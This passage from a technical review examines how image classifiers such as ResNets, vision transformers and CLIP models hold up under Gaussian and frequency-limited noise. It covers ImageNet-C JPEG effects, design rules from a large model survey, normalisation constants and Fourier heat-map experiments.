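| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 82% |
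| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80% |

ResNet-50 makes 55 errors for every 100 that AlexNet makes on clean images, but 80 for every 100 on noisy ones, so only part of the progress on clean images carried over to noisy ones. VGG-19 did better with batch normalisation than without it, as it did in Galloway and colleagues' test of pretrained networks.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness, averaged over all 15 corruptions, barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. For Gaussian noise alone, a rough calculation from the table suggests that ResNet-50 loses more points than AlexNet. If AlexNet's average error in noise is E percent, ResNet-50's is 0.80E percent. AlexNet then loses E − 43.5 points and ResNet-50 loses 0.80E − 23.9, which is the smaller loss only if E is above about 98. AlexNet's error was probably well below that, since it was 76% in Borkar and Karam's test, which had almost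 the same average σ.

ResNet-50 therefore almost certainly lost more percentage points of accuracy than AlexNet. But it also retained a larger share of its original accuracy, which is true whenever E is above 63%. Whether robustness to noise improved between 2012 and 2016 therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Fresh noise and published JPEG files

The published ImageNet-C images, which are JPEG-compressed, can give very different results from the same noise added at test time. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on images with noise up to σ = 0.4. At severity 5, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but only 10% accurate on the published files. In one example, two noisy pictures looked almost identical to a person, but the network labelled the uncompressed one "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine"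 with 52%.

The averages over all five severities show how much this matters for a comparison:

| Accuracy in Gaussian noise | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Inception v3, trained on noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise improved results by 27 points on one test and by less than 4 on the other. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, usually most coarsely for fine detail, so the noise in the compressed file is no longer white. The noise-trained network seems to have learned to cope with white noise but not with slightly altered versions of it.

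The ordinary network lost less than 4 points to compression. Rankings of networks trained on clean images, such as those in the table from AlexNet to ResNet-50, are therefore probably fairly safe. The risk is greater when some of the compared models were trained with noise. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against adversarial images, including JPEG compression, a learned denoiser and random resizing. None of them improved ImageNet accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

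### Transformers, convolutional networks and training recipes

Kim and colleagues cite three studies from 2021 and 2022 in which vision transformers often lost less accuracy than convolutional networks on corrupted images. One possible reason is that attention can average over the whole image. Another is that developers usually train transformers with heavier data augmentation, and often on more images, than they used for older convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues object that most such comparisons treat each architecture as a whole or change the training recipe too. The comparisons also mix noise with blur and brightness changes.

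Their own survey covers 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library of image models. They measured each model's ImageNet accuracy on clean images and with freshly added Gaussian noise, drawing σ at random between 0.2 and 0.44. This range starts just above severity 3 of ImageNet-C and ends beyond severity 5.

Nine of the models Kim and colleagues list are versions of ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer that splits images of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16. Apart from one extra normalisation layer in the CLIP versions, they differ only in training and in how they normalise the input. CLIP trains an image model to match pictures with their captions. The other versions, which Kim and colleagues call supervised, learned from class labels. ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-12k are larger versions of the usual 1,000-class ImageNet-1k. All nine models finished their training on ImageNet-1k.

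| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean | In noise | Retained | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ImageNet-1k only | 80.2% | 57.1% | 71% | −169 |
| Original recipe, ImageNet-21k | 81.8% | 60.9% | 74% | −90 |
| AugReg, ImageNet-1k only | 79.2% | 62.2% | 79% | −375 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data | 85.3% | 67.1% | 79% | +158 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 85.5% | 67.9% | 79% | +143 |
| CLIP on OpenAI's data, then ImageNet-12k | 85.9% | 70.8% | 82% | +74 |
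| AugReg, ImageNet-21k | 84.5% | 71.2% | 84% | −65 |
| CLIP on LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 86.2% | 71.2% | 83% | +75 |
| AugReg2, ImageNet-21k | 85.1% | 74.5% | 88% | −107 |

Accuracy under noise ranges from 57% to 75% even though the architecture is essentially constant. The three supervised models pretrained on ImageNet-21k give the most informative comparison because they also share their training images. The original recipe reaches 60.9%, AugReg, which uses heavy augmentation and regularisation, reaches 71.2%, and its successor AugReg2 reaches 74.5%. Their clean accuracies differ by only 3.3 points.

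A model with higher clean accuracy can even be less accurate under noise. When both use only ImageNet-1k, SAM, a training method that favors solutions where small changes in the weights do little harm, beats AugReg by about a point on clean images but is 5 points worse on noisy ones.

Changing the training recipe can therefore shift accuracy in noise by 14 points, so a gap of that size between a transformer and a convolutional network trained differently isn't good evidence about the effect of attention. For example, Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 was 75.9% accurate on clean images and averaged 40.3% over the ImageNet-C noise levels. ViT-B/32, a transformer with 32 by 32 patches trained by AugReg on the same ImageNet-1k photographs, was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 58.4% in the survey's stronger noise. The difference in recipe could account for much of the transformer's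 advantage in noise.

Transformers also vary a lot in their robustness to noise. A tiny transformer with nearly the same clean accuracy as ViT-B/32, 75.5%, scored only 40.3% under the same noise.

Models have still improved a great deal. The best model in Kim and colleagues' published tables, a transformer of about 150 million weights, scored 77.5% under the survey's noise and ranked only 38th. Dodge and Karam's four networks had averaged below 20% at σ = 0.35.

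### Recomputing the design rules

From the survey and their own training experiments, Kim and colleagues derive four rules for robustness to Gaussian noise:

- use larger stem filters, which for a transformer means larger patches;
- use smaller input images;
- use average pooling, not max pooling;
- use supervised vision transformers, not CLIP ones.

They judge the survey's models mainly by rank difference, and they give a mathematical argument for doing so. Suppose that model i's accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, from pᵢ on clean images to pᵢ − ρᵢσ in noise. Two models then swap places at

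σ* = (pᵢ − pⱼ) / (ρᵢ − ρⱼ),

provided this is positive. A model climbs one rank each time it passes a model with a steeper slope, and drops one rank each time a model with a flatter slope passes it. Its rank difference is therefore a net count of swaps, and a strongly negative value suggests a flat slope.

This argument has two problems. Accuracy curves usually have a plateau and then a drop, so a straight line describes them poorly over a range as wide as 0 to 0.44. The number of swaps also depends on how many other models a model can trade places with, which is unrelated to its own slope. A model that starts in 145th place can climb at most 144 ranks, while one that starts in 1,075th place can climb up to 1,074.

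#### Patch size

The effect is easy to see in base-size transformers trained by AugReg, all with 224 by 224 images:

| | Clean | In noise | Retained | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-1k only | 74.90% | 58.44% | 78.0% | −506 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k only | 79.15% | 62.21% | 78.6% | −375 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-21k | 80.71% | 65.31% | 80.9% | −327 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 71.19% | 84.2% | −65 |
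| ViT-B/8, ImageNet-21k | 85.80% | 73.50% | 85.7% | −27 |

The first model is the most robust and the last is the least when robustness is measured by rank difference, but the whole order reverses when it is measured by accuracy in noise or by retained accuracy.

In the ImageNet-1k pair, ViT-B/32 climbs 131 more ranks than ViT-B/16 under noise but still ranks below it. On clean images, ViT-B/32 trails by 4.3 points and 213 ranks. Under noise, it trails by 3.8 points but only 82 ranks, because noise spreads out the models' accuracies and fewer models fall between the two.

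The headline figure of 506 ranks, which Kim and colleagues also give in the version published at ICML in 2026, is how far this one model rose in the rankings, not the gain from enlarging the patches.

The published results, including those for CLIP models, contain 14 pairs of models that differ only in patch size, by one step (8 to 16 or 16 to 32), and 17 pairs that differ only in image size (224 or 256 pixels a side against 384). The next table shows how often each rule holds under each measure.

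| Measure | Larger patches better | Smaller images better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in noise | 0 of 14 | 12 of 17 |
| Retained accuracy | 2 of 14 | 16 of 17 |
| Points lost | 6 of 14 | 16 of 17 |
| Rank difference | 13 of 14 | 17 of 17 |

Kim and colleagues' own test contradicts the rule on patch size. They recommend the ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet-21k as an example of a good base-size model, but the ViT-B/8 trained in the same way is 8.2 points more accurate in noise. Smaller patches are therefore the better choice for classifying noisy images, if the extra computation is acceptable.

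This is consistent with their theorem on stem filters, which concerns only noise gain. Larger patches may well remove more noise from each output of the stem, but they also give the transformer a coarser description of the image, and the net effect is lower accuracy.

#### Image size

The rule on image size is much more reliable. Models that take larger images almost always lose more accuracy under noise, and they usually end up less accurate even though they start out more accurate. In about half of the pairs, the difference in accuracy under noise is less than a point. The largest gain from smaller images is 9.8 points, for a tiny transformer. Smaller images also take less computation, so they are usually the better choice under this noise.

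Only smaller patches reliably improve a transformer's accuracy in noise, although larger images also give it more patches to combine. With ImageNet-21k training, ViT-B/16's accuracy in noise falls slightly, from 71.2% to 70.9%, when the image size increases from 224 to 384 pixels and the number of patches from 196 to 576. ViT-B/8 has 784 patches at 224 pixels and scores 73.5%. The advantage of small patches therefore can't come only from averaging over more of them.

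#### Model size

Kim and colleagues conclude that patch size and image size matter much more than model size. This conclusion also depends on rank difference. The four models below share the AugReg recipe, ImageNet-21k training, 16 by 16 patches and 224 by 224 images.

| | Clean | In noise | Retained | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 40.3% | 53% | −111 |
| Small | 81.4% | 62.4% | 77% | −165 |
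| Base | 84.5% | 71.2% | 84% | −65 |
| Large | 85.8% | 76.6% | 89% | −86 |

Going from the tiny model to the large one adds 10 points on clean images and 36 in noise, a bigger effect than any change of patch size or image size in the tables. This effect barely shows in the rank differences, because large models already rank near the top on clean images and can rise only a few places, while the tiny one ranks near the bottom and can rise many.

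#### Pooling and CLIP

The survey results don't bear on the rule about pooling, which rests on the ResNets that Kim and colleagues trained themselves.

The rule against CLIP is only partly right. Among the nine versions of ViT-B/16, the four CLIP models average 69.2% accuracy in noise and the five supervised ones 65.2%. The CLIP models also retain slightly more of their clean accuracy on average (81% against 79%), and their ranks fall largely because they start so high. But the best supervised recipe, AugReg2, clearly beats them. It is almost as accurate on clean images as the first CLIP model in that table (85.1% against 85.3%) and leads it by 7.4 points in noise.

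All these comparisons use two numbers per model: its accuracy on clean images and its average accuracy over noise levels from σ = 0.2 to 0.44. Those numbers aren't enough to determine where a model's accuracy starts to drop, or whether two models' accuracy curves cross between clean images and that range. The models could rank differently at σ = 0.05, which is closer to the noise in an ordinary photograph taken in poor light.

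### CLIP and the normalisation constants

Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of CLIP models to the mean and standard deviation used to normalise each colour channel of the input. The supervised transformers in the survey use a standard deviation of 0.5 for every channel, while CLIP models use 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276, which are close to the real spread of pixel values in photographs.

At σ = 0.2, the noise in the normalised image is therefore 0.40 with the first set of constants and about 0.75 with the second. Let L be the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in its normalised input (its Lipschitz constant). The output can then change by at most

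L‖η/s‖ ≤ (L / s_min)‖η‖,

where s_min is the smallest of the three constants. For the same L, the limit is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times higher for CLIP.

However, normalisation scales the image and the noise alike, so the signal-to-noise ratio in each channel stays the same. A network could also cancel this scaling by rescaling its stem weights, which would change L by the inverse factor. The limit is higher for CLIP only if L is the same for both kinds of network, and there is no reason to assume that for models trained differently. Even then, a higher worst-case limit would not necessarily mean more errors under random noise.

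The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) six pretrained CLIP models on each of the five small datasets from their ResNet experiments, once with CLIP's own constants and once with the larger s = 0.5. They then tested the models in noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Accuracy in noise was higher with s = 0.5 in all 30 comparisons, by 3.5 to 21.6 points. The largest gain was on pets, where the model pretrained on LAION-2B went from 54.0% to 75.6%.

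They also tried the usual ImageNet constants (0.224 to 0.229), which are slightly smaller than CLIP's. On pets, this made all six CLIP models worse in noise. The theorem predicts that direction, but the drops in accuracy aren't proportional to the increases in the limit. For OpenAI's CLIP model, going from 0.5 to CLIP's constants raises the limit by 91% and lowers accuracy by 7.1 points. Switching from CLIP's constants to ImageNet's raises the limit by only another 17% but lowers accuracy by a further 11.8 points.

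Other results suggest that the swap changes the fine-tuning itself as well as the network's sensitivity to noise. On aircraft, s = 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 points for the five CLIP models without labelled ImageNet training, a gain that sensitivity to noise can't explain. Retained accuracy also rose, so better fine-tuning on clean images doesn't fully explain the results.

In three models without CLIP training, the same procedure showed s = 0.5 beating CLIP's constants by only 0.3 to 3.7 points under noise. The effect therefore seems to depend on how the constants interact with the pretrained weights, since if the constants alone determined sensitivity, CLIP's smaller constants should have hurt these models about as much as they hurt the CLIP models. When a CLIP model is given s = 0.5, it starts fine-tuning on images with about half the contrast its stem received in pretraining.

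Kim and colleagues also tested other possible causes. They trained two transformers that differed only in whether they had the extra normalisation layer found in CLIP models. The one with the layer was more accurate in noise, so the layer isn't the cause. They also replaced parts of a CLIP model with the corresponding parts of a supervised one before fine-tuning. Replacing a single weight matrix in the last block helped most, raising accuracy on noisy pet images from 58.4% to 63.8%, but changing the constants raised it much more. These swaps can't rule out that the pretrained weights matter, because parts from different networks don't work well together. Replacing the stem, for instance, cut clean accuracy to 51.3%. Training the same transformer from scratch with each set of constants would be a cleaner test.

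### Vision foundation models after fine-tuning

CLIP models are vision foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. The fine-tuning experiments can also be used to compare these models with ordinary supervised ones while holding the normalisation constants fixed. Every model in the next table is a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with s = 0.5, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy in noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. MAE is a self-supervised method that trains a network to fill in hidden image patches, without labels or captions.

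| Pretraining | Pets | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 95.6%, 92.6% | 88.7%, 83.7% | 77.3%, 71.0% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 94.4%, 89.2% | 81.8%, 67.8% | 67.2%, 53.6% |
| CLIP, DFN-2B | 93.6%, 79.8% | 86.0%, 67.3% | 81.7%, 70.7% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 93.2%, 77.3% | 83.3%, 65.1% | 73.4%, 66.0% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 92.8%, 75.6% | 82.2%, 59.9% | 68.9%, 55.0% |
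| MAE | 93.3%, 75.2% | 72.5%, 38.9% | 69.1%, 44.0% |

All six models are within 3 points of each other on clean pet images, but the gap between the best and worst grows to 17 points in noise, where the CLIP models trail both supervised models by at least 9 points. All six use the same constants here, so the constants can't be the only reason the CLIP models do worse in noise.

The pet and bird datasets probably favour the supervised models. ImageNet has many classes of dogs and birds, so these models had already learned from labelled pictures to tell similar animals apart. On aircraft, the best CLIP model nearly ties with the best supervised one, and all three CLIP models beat the supervised model trained only on ImageNet-1k. Extra labelled training on ImageNet-12k and ImageNet-1k, followed by the same fine-tuning, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model in noise from 77.3% to 87.2% on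 pets but lowered it from 80.2% to 76.3% on cars.

MAE is the clearest example that a model can do well on clean images and still be weak in noise. It matches the CLIP models on clean pet images, but on bird images it retains only 54% of its accuracy when noise is added, while the supervised model trained on ImageNet-21k retains 94%. MAE's pretraining used no class labels or captions, and the fine-tuning sets are small, so it had to learn the classes from relatively few examples.

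Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, use a CLIP-type network to turn the image into vectors for the language model. Noise that corrupts these vectors would also affect the answers. The drop in accuracy could be quite different from that of fine-tuned classifiers, because most questions about a picture don't require distinctions as fine as those among 200 bird species.

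## Frequency experiments with white noise, blur, fog and correlated noise

A network that is robust to white noise may still do badly in fog, partly because corruptions damage different spatial frequencies and networks vary in which frequencies they rely on. Researchers study this by adding noise at chosen frequencies, or filtering some frequencies out of the image, and measuring the change in accuracy.

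### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform expresses each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves, which look like soft stripes. Each wave has a direction, a frequency (how many light and dark cycles fit across the image), a strength, and a phase, which determines where the stripes fall. The wave of frequency zero is the average brightness. The finest stripes alternate from pixel to pixel, so a 256-by-256-pixel image has frequencies up to 128 cycles along each side. The transform loses no information. With suitable scaling, the squared strengths of the waves add up to the sum of the squared pixel values.

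White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs are strongest at low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) showed this for CIFAR-10 by averaging the spectra of its images. The amplitude of a wave in a photograph is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency, so its power is roughly proportional to 1/f².

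Suppose a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels follows this rule and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Its frequencies can be divided into octaves, bands whose upper limit is twice their lower limit. The octave from f to 2f is a ring of area 3πf² in the frequency plane, so the number of waves in it grows as f². This exactly offsets the 1/f² fall in the power of each wave, so every octave holds about 14% of the image's power. The noise power in an octave is proportional to the number of waves, so it grows as f².

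| Cycles per image | Share of noise power | Image power / noise power, σ = 0.1 | Image power / noise power, σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.01% | 6,070 | 420 |
| 2–4 | 0.06% | 1,520 | 105 |
| 4–8 | 0.2% | 380 | 26 |
| 8–16 | 0.9% | 95 | 6.6 |
| 16–32 | 3.7% | 24 | 1.6 |
| 32–64 | 15% | 5.9 | 0.41 |
| 64–128 | 59% | 1.5 | 0.10 |

(The remaining 21% of the noise and 2% of the image are in diagonal waves above 128 cycles.)

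Noise therefore obscures fine detail first. In this example, it is stronger than the image above about 11.5/σ cycles, which is 115 cycles at σ = 0.1 and 30 cycles at σ = 0.38, the worst noise in ImageNet-C. Frequencies below 32 cycles contain 70% of the image's power but only 5% of the noise's, so a network that relied on them alone would avoid most of the noise.

### What other corruptions do to the waves

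Let X(f) be the part of a clean image at frequency f. Four common corruptions change it roughly as follows:

- White noise gives X(f) + N(f), where N(f) is random and unrelated to the image.
- Blur gives h(f)X(f), where h(f) is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones.
- Contrast loss gives cX(f), with c below 1, at every frequency except zero.
- Fog gives cX(f) + V(f), where V is a bright, slowly varying veil.

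Contrast loss changes the image by (c − 1)X(f), which is a weaker, inverted copy of the image. This change is mostly at low frequencies only because the image is mostly low-frequency. Dividing by c would restore the image, apart from rounding errors, whereas subtracting noise requires knowing what the noise was. A network can still fail on low-contrast images because its features respond more weakly than they did in training.

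Yin and colleagues measured where each corruption acts by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and computing

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where C(X) is the corrupted image and H keeps only high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, H keeps 729 of the 1,024 waves, so white noise should score about 71% before clipping. Blur also changes mainly high frequencies, while fog and contrast loss change mainly low ones. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found much the same division on ImageNet-C, with frost and brightness changes on the low side. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) places JPEG compression in the middle.

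### Why averaging doesn't cancel correlated noise

Suppose the noise in any two of N neighbouring pixels has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

Averaging over a 3 by 3 window reduces the standard deviation from σ to σ/3 when ρ = 0 and to about 0.75σ when ρ = 0.5, but leaves it at σ when ρ = 1. No amount of averaging can reduce it below σ√ρ.

*Image Restoration Learning via Noisy Supervision in the Fourier Domain* (2025) models stripes, band-limited noise and pink noise as white noise that has passed through a filter. If the white noise has variance σ² and the filter's response at frequency f is G(f), the filtered noise has variance σ²|G(f)|² at that frequency. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses high frequencies, so it removes little of the noise if the filter has confined it to low frequencies.

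When noise has the same 1/f spectrum as a photograph, a classifier cannot improve the ratio of image power to noise power by relying on particular frequencies. In the example above, at σ = 0.1, the ratio would be 6.25 in every octave. With white noise of the same total power, it would be 6,070 in the lowest octave.

An experiment in *What's the relationship between CNNs and communication systems?* (2020) is consistent with this reasoning. A convolutional network made more errors on flower photographs when the isolated points of salt-and-pepper noise were enlarged into squares, triangles and rhombuses at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio.

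### Fourier heat maps

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time. The steps are:

1. Choose a frequency and direction, and build the wave U with a length of 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed length v and a random sign, and add it to a test image, with a separate sign for each colour channel.
3. Measure the error rate over many images.
4. Colour one point of a square map by that error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre, and repeat for every wave.

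The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 test images and v = 4, which gives a root-mean-square change of 4/32 = 0.125 per pixel. They compared three versions of a 28-layer WideResNet, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with noise augmentation (σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1).

The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both made the network far more robust at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the very lowest. ResNet-50 behaved similarly on ImageNet, with and without noise augmentation.

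Single waves can reduce accuracy much more than white noise does. On ImageNet, some waves with v = 24, a change of about 0.11 per pixel, pushed accuracy below 10% although the object remained recognisable. In white noise of nearly that strength, Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 still labelled about half of its images correctly. White noise has very little of its power in the most harmful waves.

Yin and colleagues then tested bands of frequencies. They filtered Gaussian noise so that it contained only low or only high frequencies, and rescaled it to a length of 8 in each channel, or 0.25 per pixel. In the narrowest low band, which contained only the 3 by 3 block of frequencies around zero, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. In high-frequency noise of the same length, it had by far the highest error rate. The length of the noise alone therefore can't determine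 which network is more robust.

Heravi and colleagues used noisy images to fine-tune the convolutional layers of networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs. After fine-tuning, the average frequency response of the first-layer filters covered a narrower range of frequencies.

A network can acquire a similar bias without training on noisy images. Saikia and colleagues penalised differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output, so the layer learned to produce smoother maps. The penalty improved accuracy on all the high-frequency corruptions but reduced it on brightness, contrast and fog. It also raised clean error on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 11.8% to 14.8%.

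### Filters in front of the network

In another test, Yin and colleagues filtered the network's input during both training and testing. The low-pass filter kept a 15 by 15 block of waves on CIFAR-10 (22% of them) and a 45 by 45 block on ImageNet (4%). The high-pass filter was much milder. It was centred on the highest frequency and kept 31 of 32 rows and columns of waves on CIFAR-10 and 223 of 224 on ImageNet, so it removed only the average brightness and the waves whose stripes run exactly horizontally or vertically.

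The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities of each corruption. For CIFAR-10, it uses shot noise in place of Gaussian noise, which their results don't include.

| | Ordinary | Noise augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
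| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast loss | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast loss | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The low-pass filter raises accuracy under noise and blur and lowers it under fog and contrast loss on both datasets, as the frequency account predicts. The high-pass filter lowers accuracy in every CIFAR-10 test, by 14 points under shot noise but only 2 under fog. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy by 7 points under fog and 5 under contrast loss.

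Noise augmentation must teach a network more than to ignore fine detail. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter removes 96% of the noise power, which is equivalent to cutting σ by 80%. Yet it raises accuracy in noise by only 4 points, compared with 25 for noise augmentation. A network trained on clean, filtered images presumably learns to use faint patterns in the remaining frequencies, and the noise left there is enough to hide them.

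The other is contrast loss on CIFAR-10, where noise augmentation lowers accuracy by 25 points and the low-pass filter lowers it by only 13, even though the filter removes more than three quarters of the waves. One possible explanation is that a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint patterns at any frequency, and contrast loss makes the whole picture faint.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

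If only a corruption's spectrum mattered, training on noise with the same spectrum should help a network classify images with that corruption. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on images with "fog noise" and testing it on images with the benchmark's fog. To make fog noise, they gave each wave an independent random strength, with a variance chosen to match that wave's typical strength in the benchmark's fog.

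| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Accuracy fell at every severity, and by 28 points in the thickest fog. Lower accuracy on clean images probably explains little of that drop, since the loss in the lightest fog was only 5 points. The training did improve the network's heat map at low frequencies, so robustness to single low-frequency waves didn't carry over to fog, which is made mostly of such waves.

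A spectrum gives the average strength of each wave, but not how the waves line up with each other or with the image. Fog noise brightens some regions and darkens others at random, whereas fog always adds light and reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it. Learning to ignore random shading therefore doesn't teach a network to recognise a faded object.

Yin and colleagues suggest as a further reason that photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so a network can ignore fine detail but not broad shading. Their filtering experiments support this difference in importance, since accuracy dropped much faster when they removed low frequencies than high ones. Even so, networks trained only on high-frequency content, which is almost invisible to people, reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet.

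Saikia and colleagues had more success with ordinary contrast changes. They started from a network trained with AugMix, a method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, and fine-tuned it on images with altered contrast. The network became more accurate on images with fog, frost and changed brightness, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Contrast changes resemble fog in more than their spectrum, because both depend on the image. But the frequency account has trouble explaining why the same fine-tuning improved accuracy on some kinds of noise and reduced it on blur, though both are high-frequency corruptions.

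The trade-off between low and high frequencies is not inevitable. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) added single waves of all frequencies to AugMix. On CIFAR-10, the average error with waves of length 2 fell from 28% to 9%, and the error for the worst wave fell from 83% to 15%. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-100-C, the only substantial losses were on contrast and on impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Impulse noise is a high-frequency corruption, so training on high-frequency waves should have helped there. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective is.

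### Tests with correlated and band-limited noise

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built new test sets from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Three of these corruptions allow a comparison by frequency. Blue noise scatters dark pixels in a mostly high-frequency pattern, brown noise has mostly low frequencies, and plasma noise looks like smooth clouds. The table gives error rates for ordinary networks and for networks trained with noise in two ways. Patch Gaussian adds white noise to square patches of the training images. Rusak and colleagues' method trains on learned harmful noise, here in a version where the noise can be correlated over 3 by 3 pixels.

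| Error rate | Blue noise | Brown noise | Plasma noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 68.6% | 37.5% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet, Patch Gaussian | 60.3% | 38.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, learned noise | 35.8% | 41.0% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 42.9% | 27.2% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian | 9.0% | 30.1% | not tested |

Training on noise made networks much better on blue noise and slightly worse on brown and plasma noise. The losses were only 1 to 4 points, but they occurred in all five comparisons. The learned-noise network is a single published model with its own training settings, so its figures are less certain than the others, which average several runs.

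Training on noise correlated over 3 by 3 pixels evidently didn't make the network robust to noise that varies slowly across the whole picture. But Rusak and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on snow, whose flakes resemble the small clumps in the training noise. The distance over which noise is correlated therefore seems to matter.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used band-limited noise to compare 76 pretrained networks. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, cut their contrast to 20% so that the noise would not need clipping, and added noise one octave wide at seven frequencies. The networks sorted the pictures into 16 broad categories. The researchers found the noise level in each octave that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to each network's results to measure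 the width of the frequency range it was sensitive to.

Every network was vulnerable to a wider range of noise frequencies than people were. The range was 1.0 octave for people, compared with 2.3 octaves for a base-size vision transformer and 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the narrowest and widest of the networks. Networks are therefore vulnerable to noise at frequencies both higher and lower than those that disturb people.

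Adversarial training widened the range, which seems at odds with the heat maps of Yin and colleagues, where it made networks more robust at high frequencies. The low contrast of the pictures may explain the difference. Adversarial training trains a network to ignore small changes in pixel values, and in a picture at 20% contrast the object itself consists of small changes. Such a network may be close to 50% accuracy even without noise, so noise in almost any octave would push it below that level.

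Noise also affects models that answer questions about pictures more at some frequencies than at others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two sizes of InternVL3 with bands of Gaussian noise of equal variance. The noise was most harmful at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting faint patterns.

### How convolutional networks and transformers differ

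*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) compared a vision transformer with a ResNet by adding random noise from one narrow frequency band at a time. The ResNet lost more accuracy under high-frequency noise, and the transformer lost more under low-frequency noise. The paper's formula doesn't rescale the noise, so higher bands, which contain more waves, probably had more noise power. That would distort the shape of each network's accuracy curve across frequencies, but not the comparison between the networks at any one frequency.

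Park and Kim found that attention layers mostly weakened the high frequencies of the feature maps, except at the start of the transformer, where attention strengthened them. Convolutions also strengthened high frequencies, as did the transformer's other layers, which process each patch separately.

Attention averages the patches' vectors, so differences between patches tend to shrink. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that attention acts as a low-pass filter. It also proves that skip connections and the layers between attention blocks only slow the loss of high frequencies, because they amplify all frequencies alike.

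These frequencies describe variation from patch to patch, not pixel to pixel. A 224 by 224 pixel image has a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the image. The stem has already encoded any finer detail in the vectors. Attention can still average out white noise, because the noise is independent between patches. Noise of only a few cycles per image is nearly the same in neighbouring patches, so it survives the averaging. This could explain the pattern Park and Kim observed.

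Experiments that remove frequencies from the image support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), convolutional networks lost accuracy fastest when a filter removed fine detail (high frequencies), and transformers when it removed broad shading (low frequencies). The study also tested MLP-Mixers, which split the image into patches as transformers do but combine them with fully connected layers instead of attention. Their results were closer to those of the convolutional networks, so splitting the image into patches isn't enough to produce the transformer's reliance on low frequencies.

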